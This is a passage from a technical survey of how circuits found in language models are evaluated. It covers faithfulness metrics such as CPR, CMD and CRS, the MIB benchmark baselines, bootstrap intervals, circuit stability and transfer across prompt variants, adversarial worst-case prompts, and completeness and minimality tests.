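*Query Circuits* points out that CMD treats errors in both directions alike. The fourth curve, whose circuits do the task twice as strongly as the model, therefore gets the same CMD as the first, whose circuits don't do it at all. This is reasonable for a claim about how closely a circuit matches the model, but the score alone doesn't show whether a method found nothing or only the helpful components.

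Adding CPR and CMD separates the two cases, provided both scores come from the same series of circuits. The sum is 1 plus twice the area by which the curve exceeds 1, apart from a difference of 0.001 because the grid starts at 0.1%. It is 1 for the first curve, which therefore has no overshoot, and 2.5 for the fourth, whose overshoot has an area of 0.75.

CMD is supposed to reward methods for finding negative components as well, but at small circuit sizes it can penalise a method for correctly identifying one. Nikankin and colleagues found a surplus of negative edges when ranking by absolute score, and this surplus can make a circuit less faithful, which raises its CMD. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, made up of +3 from a few strong edges, +2 from many weak ones and −1 from one strong negative edge. A small circuit with only the strong positive edges recovers 75% of the difference.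 Adding the negative edge lowers this to 50%, even though that edge is one of the most important in the model. The negative edge improves the match only once the weak positive edges are also in the circuit.

Reserving a share of the circuit for positive edges lowered CMD on GPT-2's IOI validation prompts from 0.041 to 0.022, but raised it on three of the other five combinations of model and task. The signs of some edge scores may also be unreliable. When the scores were recomputed on ten resamples of the training prompts, 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 had a positive score in some resamples and a negative one in others.

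### Scores that emphasise small circuits

Two papers from autumn 2026 propose replacements. Arora, Acharya and colleagues object to CPR because overshoot at some circuit sizes can hide failure at others, and because large circuits dominate the average. Their alternative, compactness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over the logarithm of circuit size. The range of sizes from 1% to 2% therefore counts as much as the range from 50% to 100%. Compactness can't exceed 1 because it counts only which answer is ahead, but it also ignores the size of the lead.

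Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, keep normalised faithfulness but cap it at 1. Their circuit recognition score (CRS) is

$$\text{CRS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, f(\mathcal{C}_{k_j})\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale. The invented method that fails up to 2% and is perfect from 5% scores 0.50, which reflects its failure at half the sizes on the grid.

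They also give a real example, subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, where the summary reverses the conclusion. One curve rises from the smallest circuits, while the other stays at 0 until the circuit contains about 1% of the components and then overshoots.

| Curve | CPR | CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises early | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Rises late, then overshoots | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores slightly better on CPR and CMD, while the early curve scores much better on CRS. The early curve is the better choice for someone who wants a circuit small enough to read. But CRS doesn't penalise overshoot, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 4 gets the maximum score. No single score addresses both problems, and a plot of the curve with size on a logarithmic axis is easier to judge than any of them.

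### Comparisons from 2024

Hanna and colleagues plotted faithfulness curves for the six GPT-2 small tasks on which EAP-IG matched or beat EAP. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's normalised faithfulness was 0 at the circuit sizes where the clean-up step left its circuits empty.

Bhaskar and colleagues used KL divergence to compare Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP at matched sparsity. In GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning could match the faithfulness of the other methods' circuits with fewer than half as many edges. It also scaled much further, to CodeLlama-13B, where its circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions kept 1,041 of 3.9 million edges when the prompt gave an instruction and 1,464 when it gave worked examples. Both circuits contain less than 0.04% of the model's edges. MIB's smallest circuit size is 0.1%, which would allow almost 3,900 edges, so its scores don't cover circuits this small.

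### MIB's baselines

MIB made these comparisons more systematic by using fixed prompts, four models and a hidden test set. The results below are for IOI and for multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. All of them use replacement values from corrupted prompts.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
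|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG performs best overall. Exact patching directly measures what EAP and EAP-IG estimate, and it performs best on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen. They suggest that the poor result on Qwen is partly because exact patching was too slow to run on as many prompts, and partly because it ablates each edge by itself. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over the edges, as Edge Pruning does, and also trains it to match the full model's output. On IOI its CPR is just below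 1 and its CMD is 0.03, as expected of a faithful method. Yet ranking by CPR puts it below exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2.

The information flow routes method keeps an edge if the source's output resembles the destination's input, without ever intervening on the model. It usually beats random circuits, but on IOI in Llama-3.1 8B its CMD was 0.83, worse than the 0.74 for random circuits.

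### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 the organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to improve on these baselines. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the edge scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG's scores. Over three combinations of model and task, the averaged scores gave a mean CPR of 1.83 on the hidden test set, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG. On IOI in GPT-2 they gave a CPR of 2.43, only slightly above the 2.39 from exact patching on the same prompts. The team tuned Edge Pruning directly on the benchmark's metrics, choosing the settings that minimised CMD minus CPR on validation prompts.

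A third team scored whole paths instead of edges. Its method had one of the best CMDs for IOI in GPT-2 (0.02) and one of the worst in Qwen-2.5 (0.57). Arad and colleagues, who reported the results, saw no clear winner and noted that the best method seemed to depend on which score was used.

Many of the gains are smaller than the differences between evaluations of the same method. On IOI in GPT-2, Nikankin and colleagues raised CPR on the public test set from 2.49 to 2.51 with better edge selection. Their baseline is EAP-IG, which scores 1.85 on the same test set in MIB's own results. The shared task's report lists their entry at 1.89, the same as EAP-IG's score on the hidden prompts. Mondorf and colleagues also say that they could not precisely reproduce the baselines. CPR values are therefore comparable only if the same code produced them, so researchers proposing a new method need to run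 the baseline themselves.

### Results from 2026

For a while, new methods mostly matched the old ones. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks and four model families. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that RelP, the gradient method they used to rank neurons, was the best attribution method on MIB.

In September 2026, MAttr, a method from Arora, Acharya and colleagues, took first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This means that its circuits favour the right answer about seven times as strongly as the full models do. MAttr learns a single ranking of components. At each training step it picks a circuit size at random, partly ablates the components ranked too low to be included, and adjusts the ranking to increase the logit difference. CPR rises with the logit difference and has no upper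 limit.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked how much of MAttr's lead is overshoot. They compared its released node-level circuits with those of their own method, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of components do the most damage when ablated together. Over twelve combinations of model and task, most of MAttr's advantage in CPR came from the part of the curve above 1. Its average CMD was about 0.92, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner. MAttr's CMD was also worse than that of MIB's random circuits, although those were made of edges rather than nodes. MAttr's ranking is still informative, because its curve rose earlier than JuntaLearner's and its CRS was higher. Although these results come from a competitor, they favour MAttr on small circuits and JuntaLearner on matching the model.

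In their main experiments, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in each of three models, with attention heads as the only candidates. JuntaLearner had a mean CRS of 0.59 for faithfulness with one setting per model, chosen by its results on these tasks, and MAttr had 0.58. The older methods depended heavily on whether the ranking used signed or absolute scores:

| Method | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
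|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Signed scores do better here partly because CRS doesn't penalise the overshoot from leaving out negative heads. But whether scores are signed matters about as much as which method produces them, and EAP-IG, the best baseline in MIB, ranks last of the three methods when scores are signed. Exact patching of single heads, the oldest method in the comparison, ties with the newest. Exact patching took 97 minutes on Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, while JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes. Patching that model's edges one by one would take far longer, and MIB has no exact patching results for the model.

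## Testing a circuit on new and rephrased prompts

A search can fit a circuit to the quirks of the prompts it ran on, so the circuit's score on those prompts may not hold for others. The easiest check is to score the circuit on new prompts of the same kind. A researcher can then repeat the search on a fresh sample of prompts, rephrase the task, and look for prompts where the circuit and the full model differ most.

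### Separate prompts for searching, tuning and testing

Bhaskar and colleagues, who broke with the early habit of scoring circuits on the search prompts, split each dataset into three parts when they tested Edge Pruning:

| Task | Searching | Tuning | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, one template | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| IOI, 30 templates | 200 | 200 | 36,084 |
| Greater-Than, 5 templates | 150 | 150 | 12,240 |
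| "He" or "she" after a name | 150 | 150 | 378 |

Researchers use the tuning prompts to choose settings such as the threshold or the circuit size. If they try twenty thresholds and report the one that does best on the test prompts, those prompts have become part of the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses 1,050 prompts per condition for the search, 225 for tuning and 225 for the final scores.

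A random split still tests the circuit only on new combinations of familiar material. If the 30 IOI templates are about equally common, 200 random search prompts will include nearly all of them, so the 36,084 test prompts will contain new names in wording the search has already covered. The researcher has to keep whole templates out of the search to find out whether the circuit works with other wordings.

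### How precise the score is

With a different set of test prompts, the score would have come out slightly higher or lower. A bootstrap estimates by how much:

1. Store the logit differences of the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit on each of the $n$ test prompts.
2. Draw $n$ of these prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Recompute the score from the stored numbers for the drawn prompts.
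4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval.

Only the first step requires running the model, so the rest takes seconds.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows how wide such intervals can be. For each of 49 test sets of 200 prompts, it drew 2,000 pairs of resamples and recorded the gap between the two scores in each pair. The 95th percentile of these gaps, which the paper calls the noise floor, had a median of 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness across the test sets and a maximum of 21.9. A gap between two estimates varies about 1.4 times as much as a single estimate, so these figures correspond to intervals of roughly ±4 and ±15 points. A lead of three points on 200 prompts is therefore weak evidence that one circuit is better than another.

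When comparing two circuits, it is better to score both on the same prompts in each resample and put the interval around the difference in their scores. Prompts that are hard for one circuit are often hard for the other, and taking the difference cancels this shared variation.

The unit of resampling should match the claim. Resampling individual prompts gives an interval for new prompts from the same templates. If the claim is about the task in any wording, the researcher should resample whole templates, keeping all the prompts in each. With only a handful of templates, this interval will usually be much wider, which is appropriate because few wordings were tested.

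### Repeating the search on a fresh sample

The bootstrap above keeps the circuit fixed. A different set of search prompts might also have produced a different circuit. To measure this, researchers run the search several times and compare the edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$ of each pair of circuits. Wu and colleagues use the pairwise Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

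$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no common edge. When two circuits of equal size partly overlap, the index is lower than the share of edges they have in common. For example, two such circuits with an index of 0.56 have 72% of their edges in common. Two random circuits, each with 5% of the model's edges, would score only 0.026.

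Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the EAP-IG search on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used 100 bootstrap resamples of the search prompts, then new datasets from the same generator, then paraphrased prompts. They also recorded the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Averaged over models and tasks, the results were:

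| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Resampling changed the circuits most, which is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data from the same source. The averages also cover different tasks, because the paraphrasing average omits subject–verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase. The table is therefore poor evidence that paraphrasing matters less than resampling.

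The instability begins with the edge scores, which vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 small by ablating the edge on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was typically about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But when many edges have scores close to the cutoff, even a small error changes which ones are included in the circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a few borderline edges could explain some of their results.

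Some of their circuits were also too small and too poor for us to learn much from them about good ones. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Swapping one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index from 1 to 0.75. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, a standard that few of the circuits in this section would meet.

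### CEAP

Wu and colleagues reduce the variation by changing how EAP-IG scores an edge. EAP-IG gives every step between the corrupted and the clean prompt equal weight when it averages the gradient, even if the activation hardly moved during some of them. Their method, CEAP, uses a quantity called conductance, which multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} \text{gradient}_k \times (a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

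Here $a_k$ is the activation at the start of step $k$. Suppose an activation rises by 2 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and does not change in the second, where the gradient is 0. This raises the output by 2. CEAP gives $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 0 = 2$, while EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 2 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gives 1. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by how much ablating each would change the output. EAP-IG can rank them in the wrong order.

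CEAP was tested separately on each template by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the four resulting circuits. Across four GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful. Better scoring can therefore remove some, but not all, of the variation between samples.

### Rephrasing the task

If a model processes two wordings differently, no scoring method will make their circuits agree. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, drawn from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Circuits for different prompts in the same template were similar, so the noise of fitting a circuit to one prompt can't explain the split. Wu and colleagues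 also found that circuits depended on the template in IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list every way of phrasing the task. They also tried models trained to have very few nonzero weights, hoping these would use one circuit for all templates. As the weights became sparser, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

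### Whether the score carries over

A transfer test, in which the researcher finds a circuit on one version of a task and scores it on another, shows whether the circuit fails on the other version's prompts. Low overlap between two circuits shows only that their edges differ.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026) ran this test on 32 versions of four tasks. The tasks were IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. The versions differ in wording, difficulty or vocabulary. The paper used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version, keeping 5% of the edges, and compared pairs of versions in three models. A circuit failed to transfer to another version if it scored lower than the circuit found on that version by more than the noise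 floor.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The losses can be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.80 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the last box. The circuit for last-box questions scored 0.93 on them. In all three models, IOI circuits failed to transfer in either direction between prompts with names and prompts with labels such as "Person X".

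The counts depend on a criterion that tests only whether the imported circuit scores lower than the local one. The eight-box circuit scored 1.98 on the two-box version, where the local circuit scored 1.11. That counts as a successful transfer, although the imported circuit is much further from the full model's score of 1. In one of the seven pairs that fail both ways, the last-box circuit scored 0.96 on questions about the third box. That counts as a failure because the local circuit scored 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to 1. The noise floor also leaves out the variation from repeating the search, so the narrowest failures may come from an unlucky set of search prompts.

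The paper's full tables include many negative scores, mostly from circuits found with plain EAP. If a circuit fails on the prompts it was extracted from, its failure on other prompts is uninformative. An EAP circuit for IOI with three people scored −0.85 on its own prompts. Of EAP's 59 scores on circuits' own prompts, 17 were below 0.3, and the paper advises against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from the weakest cells. The counts above use only EAP-IG circuits, whose scores on their own prompts were all above 0.3, with a median of 0.90.

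Overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. Only the pairs that transferred in neither direction had a noticeably lower median, at 0.45. Even circuits found on two halves of the same dataset reached just 0.58.

### Many circuits or one mechanism

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* takes the failed transfers as evidence that a model can use several mechanisms for one task, and that a search may merge them without anyone noticing. To demonstrate such merging, the paper mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset. In GPT-2, a circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI, and an IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture scored 0.63 on both, and nearly all its edges were also in one of the two separate circuits. A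 circuit can therefore do well on every version of a task because it contains several mechanisms, and its faithfulness score cannot distinguish this from a single mechanism. The paper proposes grouping prompts by their edge scores and then finding a circuit for each group. This separated the clearest cases, but for most pairs of versions the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

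*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) argues that differences between circuits' edges are often meaningless. In its main task, which is copying, the model receives five words, a target, ten other words and the same five words again, and must output the target. Only the frequency of the words in the training data changes between conditions. The paper ran ACDC three times for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

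In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs for the same condition. Yet across the models, circuits performed within about 2% as well on another run's test prompts as on their own. Edges found for only one frequency band helped on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. A more direct test replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band. In the same four models, the output then followed the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

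These results would mean little if the tests could not detect separate mechanisms, so the paper trained small transformers to have two. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Across runs, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

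The two papers can both be right because they vary different things. Changing how common the words are doesn't change the prompt's structure, but moving from names to letters or from the first box to the last may require a different computation. The papers also measure success differently. One counts correct answers, and that count can stay the same while the logit difference shrinks. The other uses normalised faithfulness.

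They even use different standards of comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also tried its copying task without the ten distracting words, in Pythia-160M:

| Circuit found | Accuracy without distractors | Accuracy with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Without distractors | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| With distractors | 88.9% | 92.4% |

The paper compares each circuit's score on the new prompts with its score on the prompts it was extracted from. The first circuit falls only from 82.7% to 80.4%, so it transfers well by this standard. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* would instead compare it with the local circuit, the one extracted from the new prompts, which gets 92.4%, and would probably call the 12-point gap a failure. The second circuit passes by either standard. The same experiment can therefore count as evidence of one mechanism or as a one-way transfer, which is the most common result in *Data-driven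 Circuit Discovery*.

When only one of two circuits works on the other's prompts, the result is ambiguous. That circuit may contain the other's mechanism, or it may just be larger. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rare words got 92.1% right on common words, while circuits for common words got 71.7% right on rare ones, but the circuits for rare words were also larger. If each circuit works on its own prompts and fails on the other's, that is better evidence of different mechanisms than one-way transfer or a difference in edges alone.

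Different wordings of a task sometimes give circuits that overlap and work on each other's prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues extracted two circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions from CodeLlama-13B, one using prompts with worked examples and the other using prompts with an instruction. Each circuit also did well on the other's prompts. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and the shared edges alone did significantly better than chance.

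These tests need edge ablation. In Pythia-1.4b, keeping whole nodes instead of individual edges raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

### Looking for the worst prompts

A circuit can have a good average score even if it fails badly on one kind of prompt. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than and the one that predicts variable names in Python documentation. For each task, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, ran the circuit on all one million pairs, and inspected the pairs where the circuit's output had the highest KL divergence from the full model's.

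They paired the prompts freely, so an IOI prompt about a kiss in a house could receive activations from one about a drink in a garden. Earlier tests had kept the object and place the same. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the change is fair, because the published explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't involve either. They also report results with the original pairing:

| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | 99th percentile, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, original pairing |
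|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

Much of the divergence comes from the free pairing, which exposes the circuit to more irrelevant changes. But the original pairing also produces some large divergences. The worst IOI pair had a KL divergence of nearly 9, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The Greater-Than circuit did best. Even in its ten worst free pairs, its top answer was the same as the model's.

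The worst cases can suggest what a circuit is missing. For the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a variable called `file`, and the circuit tended to predict `file` even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. For IOI, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed romantic objects in the worst prompts and suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to them. Six of the ten worst prompts mention a kiss or a necklace, but the other four mention a basketball. In all ten, someone with a typically male name gives something to someone with a typically female name, and the corrupted prompt appears to contain only male names. Gender is another possible explanation, and ten pairs with many repeated prompts aren't enough to decide between the two.

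Bootstrapping doesn't help estimate the worst case, because a resample can't contain a prompt worse than the worst one in the original sample. But a researcher can bound a high percentile. If they test 59 independent prompts, the largest divergence falls below the true 95th percentile only if all 59 divergences do, which has a probability of $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%. The largest divergence is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. For a tighter bound on the 99th percentile, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 prompts are enough, using roughly the sixth-highest value. Their million pairs aren't independent because they reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so the researchers suggest treating the pairs as 1,000 independent tests.

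A researcher who understands a circuit can also predict which prompts will make the full model fail. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the correct name too should cause errors. When they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, "Mary", the model preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence instead mentioned "John", the name that was already repeated, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, and they left the study of the circuit's own behaviour on these prompts to future work.

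## Completeness, minimality and other tests beside faithfulness

A circuit can match the full model on every tested prompt and still leave out components that the model uses. Suppose two heads, P and Q, both copy "Mary" to the output. The logit difference is 4 if either or both are active, and 0 if both are ablated. A circuit that contains only P is perfectly faithful. But someone relying on it would wrongly predict that ablating P in the full model destroys the behaviour, because Q would keep the logit difference at 4.

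Omitted heads can also cancel each other out. Suppose the heads in a circuit contribute 4 to the logit difference, a helpful head outside it adds 1, and a harmful head outside it subtracts 1. The full model and the circuit then both have a logit difference of 4. But ablating only the helpful head in the full model would lower the value to 3, and ablating only the harmful one would raise it to 5, so both heads affect the model's output.

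### Removing the same parts from circuit and model

Wang and colleagues test for such omissions by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. They choose a set $K$ of the circuit's nodes, ablate it in both, and compare the average logit differences. A circuit $C$ of the model $M$ is complete if the incompleteness score is small for every $K \subseteq C$:

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

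For the circuit that contains only P, there are two sets to try:

| Ablated in both | Circuit | Full model | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Their minimality test looks for nodes that the circuit doesn't need. For each node $v$ in the circuit, there must be at least one set $K$ of other nodes that makes this score large:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

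The set $K$ is needed because components can be redundant. In a circuit with both P and Q, ablating P alone changes nothing, so P would seem unnecessary under a simpler test. Once Q has been ablated, ablating P lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0.

The completeness test does not detect the two heads that cancel out. $K$ contains only nodes from the circuit, so both outside heads stay in the model in every comparison. If contributions add up, the two heads cancel each time and the score is 0 for every $K$. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván criticise the test more generally because it only removes parts of the circuit and never checks whether adding a component would change the circuit's behaviour. Here, adding the helpful head would raise the circuit's logit difference to 5.

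They also point out that completeness includes faithfulness, because an empty $K$ gives exactly the faithfulness gap. In their example, node A does the whole task, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1 and cancel out. The circuit made of A and the −1 node is unfaithful and therefore incomplete, and removing the −1 node makes it complete. The circuit with all three nodes passes the minimality test because removing only one constant makes the output wrong, although A alone works just as well. If a researcher treats the two constants as one node, the same test correctly finds that node unnecessary. Testing groups of nodes would fix this, but there are far more groups than nodes.

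### The IOI circuit's results

The completeness test also has too many subsets to check them all. Even if one ignores token positions, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, and each requires running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore tested random subsets, each class of heads, and subsets built greedily by adding whichever node raised the incompleteness score most.

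The random subsets and the classes gave only small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's average logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.) Wang and colleagues could not usually interpret these subsets, which mixed heads from several classes. A circuit that passes on random subsets may therefore be far from complete. The simpler circuit, without backup or negative heads, failed even on random subsets and classes, but under the greedy search it did about as badly as the full circuit.

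Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, but the test was lenient. The smallest effects were about 1% of the full model's logit difference, or 0.04 logits, and the researchers could choose a favourable $K$ for each head. For most heads, ablating the other heads in the same class was enough to show an effect.

Hanna and colleagues wanted to show that EAP-IG's circuits are complete but decided against this test, because it is costly and it isn't clear which random ablations are sensible. One way to reduce the cost is to ablate only one edge at a time, as Bhaskar and colleagues did when they compared each edge's effect on the model with its effect on the circuit. For an edge $e$, they measured both effects as divergences from the intact model:

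$$m_e = D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,M\setminus\{e\}) \qquad\qquad c_e = D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,C\setminus\{e\})$$

The edges that seemed to matter only to the circuit had an $m_e$ of about 0 but a small positive $c_e$. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the circuit is more sensitive to losing an edge because it lacks backup components that the model has. But $c_e$ also includes the circuit's own divergence from the model, which is present whichever edge is ablated. Some of the small $c_e$ values may therefore reflect only this divergence, and subtracting $D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,C)$ would show how many. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend checking any insight from a circuit on the full model.

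### Ablating the circuit and keeping the rest

Another shortcut is to let $K$ be the whole circuit. Removing $K$ then leaves the circuit empty, and the test is whether the rest of the model can still do the task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, measure completeness this way because sampling too few subsets can give unreliable results. They consider a circuit more complete when ablating it changes the model's output more. In the example with P and Q, ablating the circuit that contains only P leaves the logit difference at 4, which shows that the circuit is missing Q.

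Backup components make this result hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the logit difference hardly fell, partly because backup heads compensated and partly because the negative name movers, which normally lower the difference, lowered it less. One of them even began to raise it.

This also happens outside IOI. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a DeepMind paper, describes how other heads become more important when some are ablated. As a result, a component's direct contribution to the logits predicts the effect of ablating it much less well than one would expect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that this compensation is imperfect and noisy, but occurs across the whole range of pretraining text, even when only one head is ablated. Possibly 30% of it comes from the step that rescales the residual stream. If ablating a head makes the stream smaller,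 the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Compensation of this kind doesn't involve another head taking over, so there is no missing head to add to the circuit.

If the behaviour survives ablation, the circuit may lack something the model normally uses, or a backup may have taken over. Measuring what the remaining heads contribute when nothing is ablated helps to distinguish the two. According to Niels and Iván, whether a complete circuit must include backups is a design decision with arguments on both sides. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model needs to know about the backups, but someone explaining how the intact model answers a prompt may not.

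### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues explain omissions by sorting the connections into a node into three types. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. Researchers can test an edge by corrupting it in a clean run (noising) or by restoring it in a corrupted run (denoising). With two inputs that are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the gates respond like this:

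| Gate | Clean run | One edge corrupted | Corrupted run | One edge restored | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | denoising |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | noising |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | neither |

Most search methods use noising, so they tend to miss OR gates. ACDC and Edge Pruning keep only one of the gate's edges, as they did in the toy OR gate, and EAP keeps none.

The gates also show why faithfulness and completeness require different edges. The smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal disables every gate contains all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate, since an AND gate fails if any one of its inputs is removed. A circuit can therefore pass the removal test while lacking edges it needs to do the task by itself.

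Chen and colleagues' solution is to run both a noising search and a denoising search and combine the results. They classify edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. These labels are reliable only if the two circuits are similar in size. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will be mislabelled as AND.

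They tested this in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges from ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning. Ablating the combined circuits did more damage than ablating noising circuits of the same size, and the gap was largest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two Edge Pruning circuits differed on about 90 fewer edges on average with the combined search. The reduction was about 22 edges for ACDC and about 5 for EAP.

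In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always received edges from heads with the same function, while AND gates typically received them from heads with different functions. This makes sense if OR gates connect interchangeable copies. A backup head that is inactive on clean prompts is harder to explain this way, because restoring its clean output has no useful effect.

The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better than existing ones.

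### Five hypothesis tests

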